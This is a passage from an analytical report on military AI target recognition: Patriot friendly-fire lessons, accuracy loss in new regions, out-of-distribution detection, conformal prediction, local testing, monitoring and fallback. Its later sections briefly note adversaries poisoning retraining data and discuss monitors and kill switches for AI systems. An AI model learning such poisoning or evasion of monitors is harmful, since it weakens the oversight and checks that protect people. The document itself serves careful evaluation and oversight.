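After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule went untested. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

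The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving data exchange between air-defence systems, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work on its recommendations was under way.

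The US Army added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong, but he found that the changes had only partly held. Courses were not much longer, and crews still changed jobs before becoming proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the test script.

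### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

In a more recent loss that did not involve Patriot, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, seven days after its strike group entered the Red Sea, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Seck (2025) in *Five minutes of chaos*.

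Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed the mistake the same day and reported that Kuwait had acknowledged it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in October.

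The shooter was probably a fighter pilot rather than a ground battery. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report saying so, and Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also attributes all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) called the claim uncorroborated in June. If the claim is correct, the incident provides little evidence about the changes to Patriot. None of these accounts mentions AI or automatic classification.

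The Kuwaitis had reason to fire quickly. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking, and the previous morning a drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. US radar never detected that drone, and the soldiers had heard an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). After such a failure, a force may fire on weaker evidence, which raises the risk to friendly aircraft. It is unclear whether this happened in Kuwait. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the mistake "perplexing", because allied pilots train to query an aircraft's transponder first, and even one that doesn't respond has to show hostile intent before anyone may engage it.

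## Measured losses of accuracy in new conditions

The Patriot accidents of 2003 showed that rules written for one war can fail in another, but two accidents are too few to measure how far accuracy falls when conditions change. Some measurements exist for software that learns from images. The military ones have mostly reached the public through officials and journalists, without the test reports. Researchers who work with civilian satellite images publish their methods along with their results, which makes the results easier to judge, but they study floods and farms rather than tanks.

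### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental target recogniser. The program had been trained on data from one sensor's oblique view of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

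The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson gave no sample size, and Defense One reports only that the program performed well with the original view. Military Times wrote in March 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, traces such failures to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but photographing Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is much harder. Developers of military software therefore increasingly add synthetic images generated from real ones.

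### Why confidence stays high

A neural network that classifies images usually calculates a score for each possible label and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1. With two labels, "missile" and "not a missile", and scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the usual conversion is:

confidence in "missile" = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

If *s*₁ is 2.2 higher than *s*₂, the confidence is 90%. If it is 4.4 higher, the confidence is about 99%. The formula uses only the gap between the scores and doesn't measure how much the image resembles the training images.

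Training widens the gap between a model's score for the correct label and its scores for the others, because this reduces the measured error on labelled examples. Suppose that in side views a long, bright shape counted strongly towards "missile". From above, a pipe or a trailer may have the same shape, so the gap is wide and the model's confidence is high. A model with labels for three types of missile has a further problem with an image of a fourth. It has to divide 100% among those three labels, and one of them may get nearly all of it.

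The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, concludes that models cannot reliably detect when data fall outside what they learned. Its examples include freezing weather that was missing from the training data, and updates to a sensor's software, which can change the data even if the sensor and scene stay the same.

A well-calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Simpson's recogniser was about 65 percentage points too confident. A unit that acted only on results above, say, 80% confidence would probably have acted on many of the errors.

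Good calibration on familiar images is also a weak guide to how a model will do in new conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of satellite data and then adapt to particular tasks. Under simulated changes in the images, the ranking of the models shifted substantially in most of the conditions tested. A buyer who picked the best-calibrated model on familiar images might therefore not have the best one after the war moved. A later section covers separate checks for unfamiliar inputs, which are meant to address this problem.

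### Project Maven's figures

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began in 2017 by applying image recognition to drone video and later produced the Maven Smart System. Its best-known accuracy figures come from a Bloomberg report of late February 2024, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to a summary on the news site Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

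Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, says the people in the comparison were analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. It applies the percentages to objects in general rather than tanks. Military Times does too, but it attributes the percentages to the Pentagon and puts the figure for bad weather or poor visibility below 30%. None of these accounts gives the number of images or the date of the test.

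No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson published further figures in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. They also appear in two reviews (*Point, click, destroy*, 2026, and Kraus, 2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, and in her interview with The Wire China.

| Place and period | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
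| Somalia, early use from 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

These figures are newly published, but most describe software several years old. They show what happened when the programme moved, rather than measuring Maven's current accuracy. In the Philippines, people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed in snow. They also could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess damage.

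The companies behind the algorithms retrained them on satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, which helped the scores begin to recover. Manson describes overnight retraining in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both can be true, since a training run may take a night while collecting and labelling the images takes much longer. According to *Point, click, destroy*, one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

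The rows of the table measure different things and do not form a trend. The Bloomberg figure of 60% is closest to a detection rate, the Somali figure concerns positive predictive value, and the last row counts false alarms by area. At ten false alarms per square kilometre, the share of detections that are correct depends on how many military vehicles are there. If the software finds 60% of them, 20 vehicles per square kilometre would produce 12 correct detections and 10 wrong ones, so about 55% would be correct. With one vehicle per square kilometre, fewer than 6% would be.

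The 60% and 84% figures are also an incomplete comparison between software and people. Manson says Maven's developers had no human baseline at first and argued that software could search far more ground than analysts and pass on what it found for checking. That argument is a fair defence of a decision-support system if somebody does the checking, but not of an autonomous weapon.

Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the American drones she had investigated. Algorithms trained on many ship images could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. In Ukraine, Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large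 offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

### Testing on later years and the worst region

*WILDS* (2020) is a public collection of datasets for studying the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. In one of its tasks, a model has to assign a colour satellite image to one of 62 land-use categories, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". Every image is labelled with its year and one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe or Oceania.

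The standard training set contains 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, according to *Suitability Filter* (2025). *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports one test set of 11,327 images from the same years as the training data and another of 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Developers can use another 19,915 images from the years between to choose among versions of a model before the final test.

Researchers then compare scores in two ways, which *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) still used this year:

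Drop = accuracy on familiar years − accuracy on later years

Worst-region accuracy = the lowest of the accuracies in the five regions

A model's overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in one region. In an invented example, a model is right 70% of the time in four regions and 35% of the time in a fifth, which supplies a tenth of the images. Its overall accuracy is 66.5%, but a commander about to operate in the fifth region would need to know the 35% figure.

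In the 2021 experiments, accuracy was generally lowest in Africa. Africa had the second-fewest training images, but Oceania had fewer and usually did better, so the number of images does not explain the whole difference. African images may vary more, or differ more from the rest, but the ranking alone is not enough to tell.

A worst-region score must also be measured on enough images to be reliable. At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way with 25 images, and about 4 with 666, the size of the smallest group in *Suitability Filter*. A force with only a few dozen labelled images from a new country could easily mistake a poor system for an adequate one.

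The task is milder than a move to a new theatre in one respect, because the training set already includes images from all five regions and only the years are new. Accuracy can still decline with time alone. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) recommend estimating how fast a dataset loses its value and using that rate to estimate how long a system can run before it needs complete retraining. Their evidence comes from network intrusions and malware, where attackers change their methods often, so the rates would not apply to images.

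### Damage models on unseen disasters

A stricter test keeps a whole event out of the training data. Models for damage assessment use images of a place from before and after a disaster to estimate the harm to its buildings. In *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) split two datasets in two ways. One split divided image tiles at random, so tiles from the same disaster could appear in both training and testing. The other reserved an entire disaster for testing.

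The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, fell from 0.807 to 0.638 on the xView2 dataset and from 0.818 to 0.568 on BRIGHT, which combines optical and radar images. Guessing between two classes scores 0.5, so if the only classes were damaged and undamaged, the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing on xView2 and almost four-fifths of it on BRIGHT.

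Further tests pointed to a cause that researchers call shortcut learning. The models had partly learned which places were likely to be damaged instead of what damage looks like. Images taken before the disaster still helped to predict the damage, and a classifier that received only the number of buildings scored 0.629 and 0.653. A missile recogniser could similarly learn the layout of a few bases instead of what missiles look like if most of its training images came from those bases.

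Other work agrees on the direction of the effect:

- *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports that scores fell significantly when models met a dataset they had not seen. Changes to the model recovered part of the loss. On familiar images, six variants had all scored within one percentage point of the original, so the familiar test would hardly have distinguished them.
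- In the 2026 BRIGHT challenge, the winning team found that performance varied markedly between types of disaster, because each type damages buildings differently. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) describes its solution, which sorts scenes by type of disaster as part of mapping the damage.
- Earth Genome's *Cows going global* describes a detector for livestock sites. A model built for Nebraska gave creditable results in Kansas, but much farther away half or fewer of its detections might be valid, against a goal of nearly 90%. A few hundred local examples were often enough to train a good replacement.

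The Nebraska detector is the closest of these to target recognition, because it searches large areas for particular objects. Its accuracy probably fell both because the images were unfamiliar and because industrial feedlots are rarer in some countries.

The choice of test images can hide these losses of accuracy. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) warns that xBD, a widely used dataset, may have overlapping locations in its training and test images, which would inflate published scores. It recommends putting each combination of region and disaster in only one part of the data. Military buyers can ask suppliers whether any test images came from the same places as training images.

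### Whether larger models have narrowed the loss

So far, there is little evidence that model size alone solves the problem. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 image models on 20 datasets under the same conditions. The computing power a model needed for each prediction correlated only weakly with how well it outlined objects and areas in an image. Models trained on satellite data did best on images with many spectral bands, while general image models were competitive on ordinary colour photographs. The survey *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) finds that geospatial foundation models do not consistently outperform conventional ones, and that transferring models between regions remains difficult.

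Better models may lose less accuracy in new conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, so improving one usually improves the other. But in damage assessment, *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) found that the model that scored best on the usual split of training and test data did poorly on unseen disasters, while a model with less capacity did better. The paper hypothesises that the first model had memorised features of particular events and places.

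The dispute is hard to settle from published scores. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that differences in test methods often prevent a fair comparison. Even under the uniform conditions of Lehmann and colleagues, the margins of error of any two of the ten best classification models overlapped 73% of the time. Their comparison also measures general performance, not the accuracy lost when a model moves from one region to another, and it does not cover the large multimodal models that AI companies released during 2026. A direct answer would require testing small and large versions of the same model on regions missing from the training data of both.

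### How far civilian tests apply to military targets

Civilian benchmarks are good evidence that a test on familiar places overstates accuracy elsewhere. The effect appears with different models, sensors and tasks, and Maven's figures follow the same pattern. The benchmarks are much weaker evidence of how much accuracy a military system would lose. A land-use image shows a whole site, while a vehicle may occupy a small part of a satellite image. An opponent in war also tries to make the recogniser fail, for example by using camouflage, which nobody does to the civilian sites in a land-use benchmark.

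Armed forces can also take steps that a benchmark excludes, such as sending satellites over a new front and ordering retraining, as the United States did in Ukraine. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) offer a way to decide where this is most urgent. They calculate a distance between the data from two regions. In their experiments, a larger distance predicted that a model would be harder to transfer between the regions, even without labelled examples for the task. The distance would not account for camouflage and decoys that appear after the comparison.

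Image recognition is only one input to a system such as Maven, which was merging about 179 data feeds by March 2026, according to Bateman and Manson. Radio signals or a second sensor may correct a mistaken image label, but they may also seem to confirm it if analysts look for evidence only around the places the software has flagged. No public test measures the accuracy of the combined result in a new region.

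## Noticing unfamiliar inputs, abstaining, and testing before use in a new region

In the Air Force test of 2021, the recogniser kept reporting high confidence while it was mostly wrong, so its users could not have told from the output that conditions had changed. Engineers have two main ways to deal with this. They can add software that detects unfamiliar inputs and abstains, meaning it does not classify or engage and instead passes the case to a person or drops it. They can also test the system on local examples before anyone relies on it in a new region. Detection software works best on inputs that look very different from the training data, but a civilian truck that the system mistakes for a launcher usually looks quite similar to that data.

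### How a detector of unfamiliar inputs works

The detector first scores how unfamiliar each input is. One kind of score is based on distance. Before a neural network labels an image, it turns the image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. The detector stores the lists for the training images and measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest one.

Another kind of detector treats low confidence in the model's top label as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. This takes little computation, but it would probably have missed most of the errors in the Air Force test, where confidence stayed high. A third kind uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. If that network rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike those it was trained on.

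Engineers then set a threshold. They score familiar images that they kept out of training and choose a value *t* that, say, 95% of them do not exceed. For an input *x* with unfamiliarity score *u*(*x*), the rule in use is:

report the label if *u*(*x*) ≤ *t*; abstain if *u*(*x*) > *t*

A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. With the 95% setting, a system that examines 10,000 familiar objects a day sends 500 of them to analysts unnecessarily, which adds about eight hours of work at a minute each. If the system abstains on half of what it sees in a new country, the work grows to 83 hours a day. A unit without enough analysts may then raise the threshold, which weakens the protection in the new country, where it is most needed.

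Hodge and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors built into the recogniser from separate ones added to it. A built-in detector needs less computing, but its quality depends on the recogniser's. A separate detector gives an independent check, though it often works with only one model. Hodge and colleagues advise buyers to set a measurable requirement, such as a maximum rate of wrong rejections at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

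### Results for very different and slightly different inputs

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

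*OODD* (2025) tested detectors on models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For inputs very different from those classes, its own method reached 93.64%, and the next best, a nearest-neighbour distance method, reached 82.40%. Inputs that differed only slightly were harder to detect because their scores overlapped considerably with those of familiar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, also found that the gap in performance between the two kinds of input was often large for every detector it tested.

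A good AUROC does not guarantee a good result at the threshold a force uses. Another common measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. On inputs that differed slightly from CIFAR-100, the new method had the best AUROC but not the best FPR95. *OODD* prefers AUROC because it covers all thresholds. This is reasonable for comparing methods in general, but a fielded system runs at one threshold at a time, so a military buyer needs the error rates at that threshold.

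Two further problems suggest that results outside the laboratory could be worse:

- Developers often design detectors for a single type of novelty. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, points out that a system trained only to detect unusual objects may struggle if the lighting and viewing angle change at the same time. To help developers work on this, Tematelewo built a test from wildlife-camera images that contains several forms of novelty.
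- A comparison of 20 detectors that Hodge and colleagues cite found that unreliable labels in the training data clearly reduced performance. Many detectors could not separate familiar images that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. Wartime labels are often unreliable, since analysts may never learn whether a damaged vehicle was what they thought.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes a "full-spectrum" test in which known classes in altered images still count as familiar, so a good detector should accept them. By that standard, a detector should accept a launcher in snow even if the model was trained only on desert images of it. This makes the system more useful if the recogniser can still label the launcher correctly. If it can't, abstaining is safer, even though the launcher belongs to a known target class.

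### What the theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether a training procedure that uses only familiar data can produce a detector for many kinds of unfamiliar data. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), defines detection as learnable if, as the number of familiar training examples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest error that any of the available rules could reach. This must hold under every set of conditions considered.

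The paper proves that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose, for example, that a certain blurred shape could be a known launcher or an unknown kind of tanker lorry. If such tankers are rare in the new country, the best rule accepts the shape as familiar, and if they are common, the best rule rejects it. The training data come from the old region and are the same in both cases, so the procedure learns the same rule in both, and more data from the old region will not solve the problem.

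Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, learning to tell them apart can be impossible under some conditions. Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learned in several practical cases, including when images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. This fits the experiments, where detectors did best on very different inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere and need different ones for different situations.

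Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary. Under this weaker standard, several negative results become positive. This is more encouraging for researchers than for a commander, who would have to know which case the new region belongs to before relying on a figure for how much data is enough.

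### Why conformal prediction loses its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, called the coverage, such as 95%. A system can abstain whenever the set contains both "valid target" and "not a target".

Engineers start with labelled examples that they did not use for training. They score each example by how badly the model's output fits the correct label, for instance as 1 minus the model's confidence in that label, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. With *n* examples and 95% coverage, the cut-off *q* is the score at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 999 examples, it is the 950th score. For a new input, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than *q*.

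The guarantee holds because, if the new input comes from the same source as the 999 examples, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. This is true for any model, although a poor model will produce more sets with both labels.

When the war moves, the new inputs no longer come from the same source as the old examples. The model may fit correct labels less well in the new region, which pushes their scores towards the end of the ranking. If 30% of them exceed *q*, coverage is 70% instead of 95%, and users cannot see the drop from the output. Engineers can restore the guarantee by using labelled local examples to set a new cut-off. Under covariate shift, they can also give more weight to old examples that resemble the new region's inputs, but this works only if the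 old data include enough similar examples and the engineers can estimate the weights well.

Coverage is also an average over all inputs, so it can hide errors in the cases that matter. Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects and returns both labels for 9,000 of them. Those answers always include the correct label, so all 500 errors that 95% coverage allows could fall among the 1,000 definite answers, making half of them wrong.

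### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a research programme from 2019 to 2023 to develop systems that could recognise novel situations and still act effectively in them. The programme's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines a novel situation as one that violates "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions".

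*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Six evaluation teams wrote software that generated novelties, and ten other teams built the AI agents. A firewall kept the novelties secret from the agents' designers, because researchers who write their own novelties can prepare for them. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to cope with eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military domain. Examples of novelty in chess range from an opponent's new opening to captured pieces that re-enter the game.

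In each trial, an agent started with ordinary cases, and at some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling it. They recorded whether the agent noticed, how long it took and whether it had raised a false alarm beforehand. To measure the response, they compared the agent with a strong baseline agent that had no means of adapting:

novelty reaction performance = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

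*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent evaluation of its Monopoly-playing agent, which scored best on most measures. Before any novelty was introduced, the agent won 76.5% of games against three baseline players. The table shows its results for the novelties that the evaluators classed as hard. "Noticed" is the share of trials in which the agent detected the change without an earlier false alarm.

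| Hard novelty | Noticed, best agent | Noticed, best rival | Games won, best agent | Games won, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Changed layout or property sets | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Across the nine combinations of type and difficulty, the agent noticed between 32% and 90% of changes. It won more games than before with hard layout changes, though it noticed them in only a third of trials, and won far fewer with new classes, which it noticed more often. The evaluation includes no explanation for this difference, but the agent recalculated the value of each position from the current state of the board, which would have helped it with a new layout even when it did not report a change.

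Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the whole programme, that responding well to a novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Identifying the type of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt either. The programme produced no clear way to measure in advance how difficult a novelty would be. Outside reviewers had trouble verifying the results because the novelties were secret, although Holder and colleagues consider the secrecy essential.

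These results apply only partly to targeting. A Monopoly agent sees the rents it pays and can correct its estimates within a few turns. Holder and colleagues note that perception systems, such as image recognition, need someone to give them feedback, such as correct labels for some new images. In war, that feedback may arrive weeks after a strike or never. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) maps possible military novelties to the programme's general scheme so that the same kinds of measurement would work in military tests. That makes these tests easier to compare with the games, but a simulation still contains only the novelties that somebody thought to program.

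Armed forces can adopt the firewall directly by having testers in a new region choose local examples that the supplier has never seen. The supplier then cannot tune the system to pass the test.

### How many local examples a test needs

Suppose testers run the software on *n* civilian objects from the new region, and it flags none of them as a target. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *f* at 95% confidence:

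*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A test on 300 examples with no false alarms supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most about 1%. With 3,000 examples and no false alarms, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test of that size would produce no false alarms less than 5% of the time.

The next table shows the positive predictive value if the false-alarm rate is at the limit, the detection rate is 90% and one object in a thousand is a valid target.

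| Local civilian examples, no false alarms | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | Positive predictive value at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 90% |

Even after 3,000 examples with no false alarms, more than half of the flagged objects could be civilian. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower than the upper limit, but the test cannot establish that. One false alarm in 3,000 examples raises the limit to about 0.16% and lowers the corresponding predictive value to about 36%.

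Testers also need evidence for the detection rate. By the same formula, detecting 29 local targets without a miss would support a rate of at least 90%. That is far fewer examples, but there may be no enemy launchers to photograph in a country before fighting reaches it. Testers would then have to use simulations, or their own vehicles disguised as the enemy's, and the results would be reliable only to the extent that these resemble the real launchers.

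The calculation assumes that the examples are independent, represent everything the system will encounter, and have correct labels. It also assumes that the software, sensor and threshold are the same as in the test. Examples can easily fail to be independent. If 3,000 images show only 30 vehicles, with 100 nearly identical images of each, the test provides about as much evidence as 30 examples. The limit is then about 10%, and the predictive value at that limit is below 1%.

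Testers should report abstentions as well as false alarms. A system that abstains on every object will never raise a false alarm, so a test with no false alarms is informative only alongside the share of objects the system classified.

An adversary can make the test examples unrepresentative by changing tactics after the test. Suppose the test left out one kind of civilian vehicle, the enemy then starts using similar vehicles, and the civilian ones make up 1% of the non-targets the system observes. If the software flags half of those civilian vehicles, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and the predictive value falls from 47% to about 13%. The test was correct for the traffic it sampled, so more examples of that traffic would not have revealed the problem, but testers who tried to anticipate the enemy's changes in tactics might have found it.

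Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the US military's usual scale of technological readiness is inadequate for AI, because a prototype can pass a field demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. They would add separate checks on the system's alignment with commanders' intent, test evidence, governance, data and human users. Gathering the test evidence may take thousands of simulated sorties or cases. They accept the resulting delay because a failure in combat could be worse, but they don't quantify either.

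### Trials in which nobody uses the output

A force can also run the software on live data from the new region without acting on the results, which engineers often call "shadow mode". Staff choose and vet targets by their existing methods, without seeing the software's recommendations, and testers later compare the two sets of decisions.

Such a trial shows how the system handles local weather, traffic and sensor faults that a prepared set of images might leave out. It also gives a first estimate of the local base rate and shows how often the system abstains. A wrong recommendation puts nobody at risk during the trial, but the force goes without whatever help the system could have provided.

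The trial needs independent checks of what the objects were. If analysts investigate only the objects the software flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the targets it missed, so they should also check a random sample of the rest. If one object in a thousand is a valid target, 3,000 objects will contain only about three, and testers would need about 30,000 objects to see 30.

A quiet trial also doesn't test whether operators will trust the output too much once they can see it, which was a problem for Patriot crews in 2003. It doesn't test how the enemy will react either, because the enemy has no reason to react to software that is not yet affecting the war.

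### Monitoring, retraining and withdrawing approval

Test results become less reliable as conditions change, so staff have to keep monitoring the system after release. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitors that record any breach of the assumptions behind the system's approval. They also want a plan for each alert that covers the immediate response, an assessment of its effects and a permanent fix. A rise in abstentions can be an early warning, since staff can count them without knowing the correct labels.

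Tematelewo's work on rain gauges shows two limits of monitoring. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a check for unusual values misses it. Comparing each gauge with its neighbours works better, but existing methods struggled when a cluster of gauges failed together. The same could happen to drones that share one recognition model. A monitor that reacts to the first odd reading catches faults sooner but raises more false alarms, so operators also have to balance speed against reliability.

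The National Academies recommend testing the monitor itself by making the AI fail on purpose and checking whether the monitor notices.

When monitoring shows a loss of accuracy, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on local data. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, contrasts military hardware, which armies buy over decades, with AI models that may need updates within hours. It concludes from the war in Ukraine that fast software updates can affect battlefield results within months.

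In Ukraine, retrained models got better at recognising tanks on open roads, but camouflage still defeats automatic targeting in many cases, as Military Times reported. This is partly because analysts can label only the hidden vehicles they find, so the best-hidden ones are missing from both the training and the test data. The measured detection rate will therefore be too high. There appear to be no public figures on how much accuracy retraining has recovered against camouflage. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

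Retraining can also introduce errors. The National Academies warn that an adversary may manipulate the data a force collects for an update, so that the model learns a response that helps the adversary. Staff therefore need to know where local images came from and who labelled them. The old test result no longer applies to the updated model. Testers can reuse the same 3,000 examples if nobody trained on them, but each time developers use the scores to choose between versions, the scores become weaker evidence of accuracy in the field.

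Sofia and colleagues propose "incremental certification", which would approve changes step by step, and put its demonstration between 2027 and 2029. Until something like it works, a force that updates its models every few days has to choose between fast updates and full tests.

An approved system can later become "un-ready", in Browne and Bailey's term, if retraining or drift changes its performance. They recommend a fallback or "kill switch" and a way for operators to report problems. A force could also decide in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw approval. Suppose it approves a system on the basis that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, then finds eight false alarms in later checks of 3,000 civilian objects. If the true rate were 0.1%, eight or more false alarms would occur only about 1% of the time, so the force would have good reason to withdraw approval until the system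 passed a new test. Later sections cover when US rules and international law require a retest.

### Stopping or continuing at reduced function

Engineers differ on what a system should do outside its operating envelope. Hodge and colleagues say that safety guarantees no longer apply there, and that detecting an unfamiliar input may have to trigger human intervention or a safe fallback. Sofia and colleagues favour systems that adapt, with "graceful degradation and dynamic risk-acceptance adjustment rather than failure behaviour". DARPA went further and wanted systems to remain effective in novel situations.

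The case for stopping is that nobody knows the system's error rates outside the envelope. A system that adjusts how much risk it accepts has to estimate that risk, often with the same model that has just become unreliable. Stopping also gives staff a reason to find out what changed, while a system that keeps producing plausible results may hide the problem.

However, stopping can also lead to deaths. Patriot crews who had to ask permission for each shot after the losses of 2003 might have had too little time to stop a ballistic missile. An enemy who learns what makes a system abstain could easily disable it by creating those conditions.

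Much of the disagreement depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *H* be the harm from attacking a wrong object and *B* the harm that attacking a valid target prevents. On these terms alone, an attack is worthwhile only if:

positive predictive value > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

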